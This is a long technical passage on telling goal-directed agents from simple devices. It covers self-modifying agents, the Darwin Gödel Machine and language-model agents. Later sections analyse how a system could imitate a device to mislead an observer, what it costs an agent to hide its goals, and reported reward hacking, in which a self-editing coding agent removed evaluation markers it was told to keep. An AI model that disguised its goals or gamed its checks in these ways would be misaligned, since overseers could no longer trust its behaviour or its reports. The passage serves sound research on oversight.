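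### A learning rule that is also a reflex

The win-stay-lose-shift strategy from the third view can be written in two lines: repeat the last choice if it paid off, and change it if it didn't. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* describes it as a very simple, value-free strategy and adds a probability ε of doing the opposite.

The same behaviour can come from a learner that assigns values. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* compares models of people predicting which of two outcomes will occur next. In one model, the learner updates a value for each outcome. If only the most recent outcome counts and the learner never explores, the last outcome always has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. The learner therefore repeats a correct prediction and changes a wrong one.

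Suppose an observer sees every payoff and records 40 choices that all follow the rule. Describing these choices as a reflex with one unknown error rate takes ln 41, or 3.71, nats. It also takes 3.71 nats to describe them as the choices of an agent with one unknown error rate that wants payoffs, believes that exactly one arm pays at a time, and expects the same arm to pay next. The two descriptions give every action the same probability after every possible history, so neither a longer record nor a different schedule of payoffs can tell them apart.

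The observer could give the reflex one error rate after payoffs and another after failures. With 20 payoffs and 20 failures, the reflex's code length rises to 6.09 nats, which is 2.4 nats longer than the agent's. But this difference comes from the number of error rates allowed, as in the comparisons of equal freedom, and is not evidence of a goal.

Observation can still separate the reflex from learners with longer memories. A strict reflex is as likely to repeat a choice after one payoff as after two in a row. *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* tested this in rats. Among 49 rats with enough data, the probability of staying was higher after two successive wins on the same feeder than after a win in general, as value learning predicts. But switching after a loss did not fit standard reinforcement learning. The same researchers had earlier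 found that adding separate win-stay and lose-shift terms to a learning model improved its predictions. Rats may therefore combine a learning process with a reflex, which a test with only two hypotheses cannot represent.

### Planners and rewards

The reflex also fits an agent with the opposite goal. An agent that wants to avoid payoffs, and believes that the paying arm changes every round, would stay with an arm that paid and switch from one that didn't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general.

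They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner produces π, since a planner can ignore its input and always return π. With a reward of zero everywhere, this indifferent planner amounts to a device. A planner that always takes the largest immediate reward also produces π when paired with the kind of goal described in the first view, which rewards only what π does. If a pair produces π, reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward gives another pair that does.

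Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program, does not rule out such pairs. Running a planner on its reward function produces π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The indifferent pair adds only a few instructions to that program, so it is always among the shortest. The pair with the rule written into the reward is nearly as short, and reversing the signs of a pair hardly changes its length.

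A pair that people would accept as reasonable probably takes longer to describe, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how large this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on judgements of rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last part of the argument as a conjecture.

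Their result depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could express the reasonable pair as a single character. The result holds as long as simple operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest reward, have short programs. Penalising running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner either, because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself.

In an agent-device test, the indifferent planner limits the log odds in favour of the agent, as the universal device class did in the first view. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem in the gridworld by fixing the planner in advance and restricting devices to small tables. Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative" for assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone cannot supply. The reversed pair matters less for this test, since a system that consistently minimises −R is still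 an agent. It matters much more to someone trying to help the system, who could end up working against its real goal.

### Whether watching the learning helps

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy. They note that a state can include the full history, so the policy may cover what a learner would do after every possible series of rewards. This observer would find out nothing new by watching the learner learn.

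The two-armed softmax learner shows the same problem in a short record. Its choices B, A, A, B, A, A, A favoured "only A pays" over "only B pays" by 2.87 nats. Each update was the learning rate times the reward times (1 minus the probability of the choice). A learner that is penalised for choosing A, with a reward of −1, also moves toward A if its learning rate is −1. The product is the same as for a learning rate and reward of 1, so every choice has the same probability and the record has the same negative log-likelihood of 3.92 nats.

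Most observers would dismiss that explanation because they expect learners to move toward what they value. Under that assumption, a record of learning can be very informative, as in the third view. Watching a system learn helps an observer choose among goals for a given kind of planner, but it does not identify which kind of planner the system has.

### New payoffs and new environments

Changing the situation can distinguish between explanations that fit the same observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if Bob has the other two tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he will. If she knew that Bob had the better hand,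 she would fold in the first case and call in the second.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how precisely this approach can measure an agent's rewards. Their experimenter chooses how actions lead from one state to another and observes an agent that acts optimally in every environment. Suppose the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. To measure a third state's reward, the experimenter could let the agent choose between that state and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and otherwise to the worst. Each choice can halve the range of possible rewards, so ten choices can narrow it to 1/1,024.

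Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed to recover a reward function grows at most logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. The function's units and zero point remain unknown, because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because it makes every action equally good.

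New environments also affect code lengths. Suppose a mouse goes left on 20 trials with the cheese on the left. "Go left" and "go to the cheese" each encode these choices in 3.04 nats when the error rate is unknown. The experimenter then moves the cheese to the right in plain view, and the mouse goes right on the next 20 trials. "Go to the cheese" now encodes all 40 choices in 3.71 nats, while a device that goes left with one fixed probability needs 29.4 nats.

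A device with a separate habit for each position of the cheese takes only 6.09 nats. But with ten arrangements of the maze, and 20 trials and two possible moves in each, the ten habits take 30.4 nats and the goal takes 5.3. The gap grows with each new arrangement because the device needs another habit. The goal loses this advantage if the device class contains a short program for "move toward the cheese". This is why Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing a system in more tasks does not necessarily solve their problem, whereas Amin and Singh can solve theirs by assuming an optimal planner.

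A learner may also take time to notice that its payoffs have changed. After 20 rewarded choices of A, the softmax learner chooses B only 5% of the time. If the experimenter secretly moves the payoff to B, the learner takes about 20 more trials on average to try B. Until then, its choices look like those of a device biased toward A.

The difficulty can persist even when the observer controls the learner's situation throughout. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies repeated games between a no-regret learner and an opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs. The opponent tries to earn as much as it would by committing to its best fixed strategy against a learner that always responded optimally. Zhang and colleagues construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For every opponent strategy, some no-regret learner makes the opponent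 fall short of this target in one of the two games by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

A no-regret learner only has to do well on average. If it is allowed a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, it can make 100 choices that each add 1 to its regret, and a short experiment may record only those choices. The agent in Amin and Singh's setting, by contrast, acts optimally as soon as it enters a new environment.

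Zhang and colleagues also show that an opponent can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates its policy. In one of their two examples, the learner has two actions and every update increases its payoff, so whichever action becomes more likely is the better response to the opponent's current play. The opponent can vary its play until the updates reverse direction, which locates the point where the learner's two actions are equally good.

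## What counts as the system when it rewrites its own code

A chess program that can edit its own source code might send a move to its opponent and, in the same step, replace the routine that will choose its next move. The first view treats the program before and after such an edit as one long rule. This determines how to encode the edit, but not whether the goal in the agent hypothesis should be that of the old program, the new one, or a larger system that contains both.

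### An action with two parts

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, split every action into an outward part, which affects the environment, and an inward part, which sets the policy for the next step:

action = (outward action, next policy)

The next policy then chooses both parts of the next action, and so on. A policy that always selects itself never changes. In a second version of the model, the inward part of the action sets the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy optimal for that function.

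Strictly speaking, the inward part names a policy, as a file name stands for a program. There are always more policies than names, so there are some policies that no edit can produce.

Learning does not count as self-modification in this model, since a Q-learning program follows the same function of the history throughout. A Mars rover modifies itself if it drives into a rock and damages its computer, because the damage changes how it will choose later actions.

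### How an agent values an edit

Everitt and colleagues imagine a highly capable agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate future outcomes and which policy it expects to choose its future actions.

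A hedonistic agent values each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that its rewritten policy will choose its later actions.

Suppose the agent's utility averages 0.6 per step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it moves at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady utility of x per step gives a discounted total of 10x. After the edit, every move has utility 1, so assume the agent moves at random from the next step on.

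| Agent | Value without the edit | Value with the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Refuses the edit |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. No policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always sets the utility to 1. The ignorant agent is indifferent between edits, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the edits. The utility function therefore doesn't have to penalize edits, and the agent can still make harmless ones, such as speeding up its code.

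Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that a realistic agent will not change its utility function. Switching to another policy could be worth more only if that policy made a better choice at some later point, and the original policy already makes the best choice at every point. Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor change the agent's program, and an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the last assumption, pointing out that it would stop even an ignorant agent from modifying itself, since such an agent never rates an edit above staying as it is. In their version, a realistic agent may choose freely among equally good edits, all of which are harmless.

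### What goal preservation would look like in a record

The agent in the theorem acts optimally from the start, so no edit can make it more skilful, but a system with limited computing power can improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites part of its code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Such a system's policy and skill should change with each edit, while the goal an observer infers should stay the same. This prediction goes beyond the theorem, which covers only perfect agents, but an observer can test it.

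Suppose a system with four possible moves makes the best move for its goal 70 times in the 100 steps before an edit and 95 times in the 100 steps after it. Encoding the later steps with the old goal and a new error rate takes 28.2 nats. Naming a new goal from a list of four would add 1.4 nats without improving the fit. Now suppose the edit replaced the goal, and the later moves are best for the old goal only 25 times in 100. Encoding those steps then takes 140.9 nats with the old goal and 29.6 nats with the new one, including the 1.4 nats to name it.

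One edit can therefore be overwhelming evidence that a goal has changed, but only weak evidence that it has not. A single edit that preserves the goal gives odds of at most 4 to 1 against the hypothesis that each edit picks one of the four goals at random. Ten such edits give odds of about a million to one.

If the observer can see which edit the system chooses, that choice is also evidence. Suppose 16 edits are available and only two keep the system pursuing its goal as well as it can. Encoding the choice takes 2.77 nats for an ignorant agent that picks at random from all 16, and 0.69 nats for a realistic agent that picks one of the two good edits. Each goal-preserving edit therefore favours "realistic" over "ignorant" by 2.08 nats.

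If a system makes a hedonistic edit, setting its utility to a constant, every move becomes equally good, so the goal predicts the moves no better than blind guessing. Almost any regularity in the moves would then favour describing the system as a device. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its utility. An observer might then infer that survival is its new goal.

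### How limited or mistaken agents break the pattern

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do. An agent that values the future realistically but misjudges an edit can still lose its skill or its goal. Hibbard also notes that an agent may make mistakes or fail to stop other agents from corrupting its program. A changed goal alone therefore doesn't show that the agent was hedonistic.

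The theorem covers every possible sequence of inputs, but only the actions that the agent's own policies choose. A newly installed policy may behave badly after an action that those policies would never choose. An epsilon-greedy agent sometimes takes such an action at random, so even a careful edit could leave it with a policy that fails afterwards.

Some edits preserve the goal but defeat the designers' purpose. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore and then never correct its wrong beliefs about the world. If its designers meant it to learn its utility function gradually, the agent may edit itself to stop learning, because it judges each edit by its current function. In the record, a goal that had been drifting would suddenly become stable.

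### Whether the maker belongs to the system

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of agency that makes the boundary of the system important. Under this definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. With probability 0.75 it reaches the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, going left becomes the better choice, and an agent would switch once it had enough trials to notice.

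The experimenter can also find out what the mouse values for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau and colleagues' test for considering only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look optimal, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They also object that the description of a single choice between two actions is already too short to compress, but this does not apply to a record of many choices in changing conditions. If the experimenter keeps moving the cheese, the record already contains much of the evidence the causal test requires.

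Whether a borderline system counts as an agent depends on where its boundary is drawn. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat connected to it carries on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement-learning process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally would not adapt once frozen. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead ignores how a machine came about and looks for a way to interpret it as solving a decision problem with partly hidden states.

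A self-rewriting system contains part of its own creation process, which makes the causal test harder to apply. In repeated trials, the experimenter measures the policy after learning has settled, but a system that keeps editing itself may never settle. The procedure also assigns decisions to agents according to the utilities they serve and merges agents that share a utility function, so it could count a long series of versions with the same goal as a single agent.

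The number of agents also depends on the causal model's level of detail. In the actor-critic method of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents: the actor, which maximises the critic's prediction, and the critic, which minimises its prediction error. A coarser model contains one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

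### A coding agent that edits itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a frozen language model run commands and edit files. The researchers tested the agent on SWE-bench, a set of problems to fix in existing software, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

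In each of the system's 80 rounds, a selector picked a parent from an archive of working versions. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a failed task, then proposed one improvement. The parent made that change to its own code, producing a new version. If the new version ran and could still edit code, it was added to the archive with its benchmark score, and the parent stayed there too.

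The selector chooses parents in proportion to

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

A version with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth of them. After nine working children, the better version's weight drops to 0.05, so the weaker one has almost the same chance.

The edits changed the agent's tools and the way it organised its work. The first version could only overwrite whole files, while later ones could replace a particular string. Some later versions made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best. The language models, the rules of the archive and the selection formula stayed fixed.

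The best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the evaluation, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The version developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, so some of the improvement carried over to a different benchmark.

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an edit determines which policy acts next, but in this design it only adds a candidate to the archive. That protects the system from bad edits, which are common. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of new versions could still edit code.

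### One version, its lineage or the whole search

An observer could ascribe a goal to one version, to its lineage (the line of versions from the starting agent to the best one), or to the lineage together with the selector. Zhang and colleagues ran variants of the system that help distinguish these possibilities. The table's Polyglot scores come from a subset of the benchmark.

| Set-up | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
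|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The selector always picks the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working version edits itself, without an archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The goal "complete the assigned programming task" seems to be enough to explain what a single version does. Each version receives the proposed improvement as another task, so the observer need not add a desire for self-improvement. This goal may well stay the same from version to version, as goal preservation predicts, but that doesn't require foresight from the versions, because the fixed language models and the requirement that every new version can edit code already favour it.

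The researchers identified the lineage after the fact, because it ended with the best score. That selection may partly explain why the lineage looks more purposeful, as its score rises from 20% to 50% with only two dips. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, five rises in a row would have a probability of 1/32, equivalent to 3.5 nats of evidence against chance. Picking the best of 80 versions in hindsight can account for up to ln 80, or 4.4 nats. An observer should therefore score the whole archive or include the choice of lineage in the code length.

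The last row of the table is stronger evidence against ascribing the goal to the lineage alone. Here each working edit does set the next policy, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues, without any comparison of the versions' scores. Performance hardly improved. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of the new versions could still edit code, and a poor edit hampered later ones.

With the selector and archive in place, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two-thirds of the full gain, even when the starting agent made every edit. Letting improved versions make the edits added another 11 points. The goal "achieve a high benchmark score" therefore fits the lineage and selector together better than it fits either a single version or the lineage alone. The comparison has limited precision because the researchers report only one score per benchmark for each variant. Three runs of the full system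 on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Another experiment resembles the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues. When the researchers ran the search only on Polyglot's Python tasks, the resulting agent did slightly better on Python and worse on the other languages than an agent developed on all the languages. The search as a whole adapted to what its benchmark rewarded, but a single version given the same proposed edit would not be expected to act differently just because the selection formula had changed.

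The best boundary also depends on what the observer wants to predict. A version's own goal may be enough to predict how it will handle its next task, but predicting which versions will survive 80 rounds requires including the selector in the system. A still wider boundary would include the researchers, who chose the benchmark just as the thermostat's designers chose what it should do.

The selector's target can also differ from what the designers want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a lineage whose members choose between two actions, exactly one of which succeeds in each generation. The lineage grows fastest when the share choosing each action equals that action's probability of success. Otherwise, its growth rate falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If one action succeeds 80% of the time but a faulty evaluator steers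 the lineage toward choosing it 60% of the time, the lineage eventually loses 0.09 nats of growth per generation. Generating more variants only brings it to the wrong target sooner. An observer would then infer the goal built into the evaluator, not the designers' goal. Selection by actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

Other self-modifying systems move the boundary again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of whole clades. A clade is a version together with all its descendants, so the search evaluates a unit larger than one version. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. An observer can no longer treat that procedure as a fixed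 part of the creation process. Live-SWE-Agent, also covered in the survey, changes its own tools while running, so even the record of a single task may contain the work of several versions.

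## Whether a system can steer the verdict

A developer could search over versions of a program and keep those that score high on an agent-device test, which would change how later versions behave. A capable system might also choose its actions to influence the verdict. Suppose a system with a goal acts like a simple reflex for 1,000 steps while an observer records it, and the test favours the device hypothesis. The verdict is correct for those steps, because a short mapping from inputs to actions describes them best. The observer would be wrong only if they assumed that the verdict also held for later steps.

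### How far a verdict extends

The rules "follow this reflex" and "follow this reflex for 1,000 steps, then pursue this goal" give the first 1,000 actions the same probability, so the record of those actions cannot change the odds between them. If the second rule's prior weight is a thousandth of the first's, the ratio is still a thousandth at step 1,000, whether the log odds favour the device by 5 nats or by 500.

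How long an observer should trust a verdict therefore depends on the observer's prior over changes. Suppose the observer assumes that the system's class is redrawn at the falling switching rate from the second view, and that each draw is equally likely to give "agent" or "device". The chance of no new draw between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is then 1,000/2,000, or one half. An observer who is practically certain of "device" at step 1,000 should give it a probability of 0.75 at step 2,000 and 0.55 at step 10,000.

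The score does guarantee something about chance. Suppose a system's actions follow the probabilities of the agent mixture A. The average of D/A over all possible records is then

Σ A × (D/A) = Σ D = 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1/K chance of reaching K. Log odds of −7 correspond to a K of about 1,097, so an agent that follows the probabilities in A gets a score that low in fewer than one record in 1,000. This bound does not apply to a system that picks its actions for their effect on the score, because such a system does not follow those probabilities.

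### Steering and selection

A system steers the verdict if it acts as it does because of the effect on the verdict. Selection can produce the same record even if no version of the system represents the test. If a developer tests 1,000 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the lowest log odds, the chance that at least one version scores −7 or less could be as high as 1,000/1,097, or 91%. Correcting for picking a version in hindsight adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the log odds, which cancels almost all the evidence for "device".

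Training toward a faulty score works similarly. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage moves toward its evaluator's target equally fast whether the target is right or wrong, so the evaluator's measurements don't reveal the error. The population recovers only if it also contains a lineage with the right behaviour, which gradually outgrows the other.

This recovery is slowest when the error is small. In the earlier example, where the right target is 80%, the population's shortfall in growth eventually halves about every four generations with a target of 60%, but about every 1,100 generations with a target of 79%. The model does not represent any intention to mislead.

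The causal definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues suggests a way to tell steering from selection. If the verdict no longer had consequences, a system that was steering it would have reason to behave differently, while a version produced by selection would behave as before. Selection would respond only by keeping different versions in later rounds. A record made under unchanged conditions cannot show the difference between the two systems.

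Zhang and colleagues used their Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it had not run. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation relied on, despite instructions not to change them. A search can therefore find a system with a perfect score that lacks the property the score is meant to measure.

The edit is much weaker evidence about the descendant's goals. It replaced the markers with a differently structured log, a change a programmer might also make to tidy the code, and the search would have kept it for its score either way. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the functions were visible. This suggests that information about the scoring matters, but it does not establish what this version was pursuing.

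Repeated trials would be more informative. If the experimenters kept changing what the score depended on and the edits followed each change, tidying would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### The price of imitation

An agent that imitates a device loses utility unless the device's actions are also the best ones for the agent's goal. The loss is the value of the agent's best policy minus the value of the policy it follows.

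Suppose the right action earns 1 per step, a wrong one earns nothing, and the reflex is right half the time. With a discount factor of 0.999, always acting correctly is worth 1,000 in total, and imitating the reflex for the first 1,000 steps loses 316 of that. Acting correctly on every later step is worth 368, discounted to the start, so the verdict would have to add about 0.86 to the reward for each of those steps to make up for the loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the imitation loses 50 out of 100, and everything after step 1,000 is worth 0.004, so the agent has practically no reason to imitate the reflex for that long.

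Research on deceptive planning measures the loss in the same way. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, study agents that conceal which of several known reward functions they are pursuing. They measure how much expected discounted reward the agent loses on its real reward function. Of their two models, the one that deceived observers more also earned less reward.

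The observer in their study infers the goal from a related quantity. For each candidate reward function, it adds up how much value the agent gave up at each step by not taking the best available action. With equal priors, a candidate's probability is proportional to e^(−total value given up). If the agent has given up 2 units more on its real goal than on the only alternative, the real goal has a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. In tests with an automated observer and with 69 people, the real reward function still became clearer as the agent took more actions.

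Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, measures the price for a radar that divides limited resources among its measurements, much as a shopper divides a budget among goods. By a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, some utility function explains such a record exactly when a certain set of inequalities has a solution. The radar's real utility function satisfies them with some margin, and a smaller margin makes it harder for an observer to single out. The price of reducing the margin by a given share is the smallest total utility that the radar must give up:

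price = minimum of Σ [U(best response) − U(actual response)]

According to *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), a radar loses the most performance when it fully masks its utility function, and leaves the function exposed if it sacrifices no performance. Krishnamurthy reports that small sacrifices can already mask the function significantly. The calculation finds only a local minimum, so the necessary loss may be smaller than the calculated one.

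In both settings, the agent hides which goal it has, but not the fact that it has one. The masked radar's responses still pass the test for utility maximisation, though only barely, so the radar would not look like a device. Neither work estimates how much utility an agent would lose by making itself look like one.

The price of hiding a goal altogether can be worked out for the earlier example with two actions, if the device is simply a coin toss. The evidence per step for its goal is then the goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues, which for an agent that is right with probability q is

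ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The evidence per step is 0.69 nats for an agent that is always right and 0.37 nats for one that is right 90% of the time. An agent that gives up a tenth of its reward therefore removes nearly half of the evidence per step, which is consistent with Krishnamurthy's remark about small sacrifices.

But evidence accumulates, so to keep the expected total below 3 nats, the agent can be right at most 62% of the time over 100 steps, 54% over 1,000 and 51% over 10,000. As the record grows, the agent's loss per step approaches what it would lose by tossing a coin at every step. These figures ignore the few nats needed to learn the agent's error rate, and they assume that the observer's list of possible goals includes the real one.

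### How quickly an observer recovers

Suppose the system acts like a device for 1,000 steps and then pursues its goal openly. Each of the first 1,000 steps favours the device by 0.5 nats, and each later step favours the agent by the same amount. With even priors, the ordinary Bayesian comparison gives log odds of agent to device of −500 at step 1,000, which return to zero after another 1,000 steps.

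An observer can shorten this by applying the falling-rate update to the agent and device classes, as in the second view, and not only to goals, as Orseau and colleagues do. After step 1,000, the update gives the agent class at least

1/1,001 × 1/2 = 1/2,002

of the total weight, however strongly the record has favoured the device. The most that the agent class has to make up is therefore ln 2,002, or 7.6 nats, which takes at most 16 steps. Running the update step by step gives 13, because the agent class keeps some of the weight it received in earlier updates and receives a little more after each new step.

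The table shows how the recovery time depends on the length of the first phase.

| Steps favouring "device" | Steps to recover, ordinary comparison | Steps to recover with switching, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 |

Both methods recover more slowly when the evidence is weaker. If each later step favours the agent by only 0.05 nats, the ordinary comparison takes 10,000 steps to recover from 1,000 device-like steps, while the comparison with switching takes at most 153.

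The drawback of this speed, as in the second view, is that the answer applies only to the present, not to the whole record. At step 1,016, the switching observer rates "agent" as more likely for the next step, although the log odds for the whole record are still −492.

Faster recovery also makes false alarms more likely, because 7.6 nats of contrary evidence can now reverse a verdict that 500 nats supported. If the system is still following the device's probabilities, the guarantee about chance applies with the roles of A and D reversed. A stretch starting at a given step then has at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing that much evidence for the agent by a given later step. A long record contains many such stretches, so we should expect an occasional false alarm.

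No switching prior helps if the recording stops before the behaviour changes. The 16 steps have to be in the record.

### Longer records and changed conditions

A longer record helps most when the system cannot detect when it is being recorded. A system can behave differently under observation only if observation changes something in its history of inputs and actions. If recording leaves no trace in the inputs, the observer can choose episodes at random and treat them as a fair sample. If the system pursues its goal openly in 1% of episodes, the chance that 300 randomly chosen episodes include none of these is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If all 300 look device-like, the observer therefore has good reason to extend the verdict to nearly all episodes of the same kind, but not to new kinds of situation.

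Repeated observation also lets the observer learn, though the system may learn too. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that fixed concealment plans become less effective against an observer who learns from past episodes, but that a planner that also adapts can remain effective.

Varied conditions make imitation harder to sustain, because following the reflex may lose little reward in one situation and a lot in another. In the example, the observer could raise the reward for the right action from 1 to 100 in some episodes. An agent that values a "device" verdict at 20 would then do better to drop the imitation whenever the reflex would lose it the 100. If the system keeps to the reflex, it may really be a device, it may value the verdict more than the reward it gave up, or the observer may have assumed the wrong goal. The experiment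 can therefore rule out some combinations of goal and motive, but not all.

Krishnamurthy describes a more formal way to choose such changes. An observer sends the radar signals and measures its noisy responses. The test keeps the chance of rejecting a real utility maximiser below a chosen level. Within that limit, the observer adjusts the signals to reduce the chance of accepting a system that does not maximise utility. Each adjustment needs only two noisy estimates of that chance, however many numbers describe the signals, but the method finds only a local optimum.

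These signals guard against mistaking a device for an agent. An observer worried that an agent is imitating a device needs to guard against the opposite error, and would have to choose test conditions under which the agent is most likely to behave differently from a real device.

Evidence from inside a system could help distinguish processes that produce identical behavioural records. For example, one system may look up the reflex's action, while another works out what would serve its goal and then chooses the reflex's action anyway. Finding the second process would be a good reason not to extend a device verdict beyond the record. It would not change the verdict on the record itself, which concerns only behaviour.

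Internal measurements can fail in the same way as behavioural ones if a search selects for them or the system can edit them. The markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendant removed, for example, were part of the program's own log. An observer of a self-rewriting system therefore needs measurements that the system cannot alter.

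## What has been measured on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a growing text, usually writes out some reasoning, and picks an action, often by calling a software tool. Researchers have measured how well these agents pursue a goal and how far they drift from it during a long task. Most of these studies compare the agents' behaviour with a goal the researchers set, and few compare it with a description that involves no goal.

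### From gridworlds to fine-tuned models

An early attempt to take the agent-device idea beyond small gridworlds came from Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They ask how a policy is likely to have come about. A random policy takes an arbitrary action in each state. A reward-based policy comes from drawing a random reward function and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score of a policy is

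G = P(policy | reward-based sampling) / P(policy | random sampling)

With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10, or about a million, deterministic policies. If reward-based sampling produces a policy once in 100,000 draws, that policy has a G of about 10.5, which is 2.35 nats in favour of the agent hypothesis. The logarithm of G is a form of log odds in which the device hypothesis assigns equal probability to every deterministic policy.

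Nobody can enumerate all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies that were reward-based and policies that were not. Their measure is G = p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that a policy is reward-based. They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states. The most useful feature was whether the policy contained actions that leave the system in the same state, which reward-based policies tend to avoid.

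Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from only one or ten tokens per text, as a rough analogue of a reward that is rarely given. They then tested whether a classifier could tell the copies apart using their internal activations. On copies fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked them in the right order, and Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the copies that learned from every token.

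This result concerns how the copies were trained. The score does not measure behaviour, and learning from one token does not give a model a goal. The method also assumes one fixed action per state, so it cannot represent a policy that learns.

Later work mostly drops the rival description and starts from a goal, as the maximum entropy measure of MacDermott and colleagues does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their capabilities on tasks that need several of them, and reports that most models are not fully goal-directed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits utility functions to models' preferences over outcomes and lotteries, and reports that larger models look more like expected-utility maximisers. That result compares different models and does not follow any one system as it changes.

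### A language model in a grid

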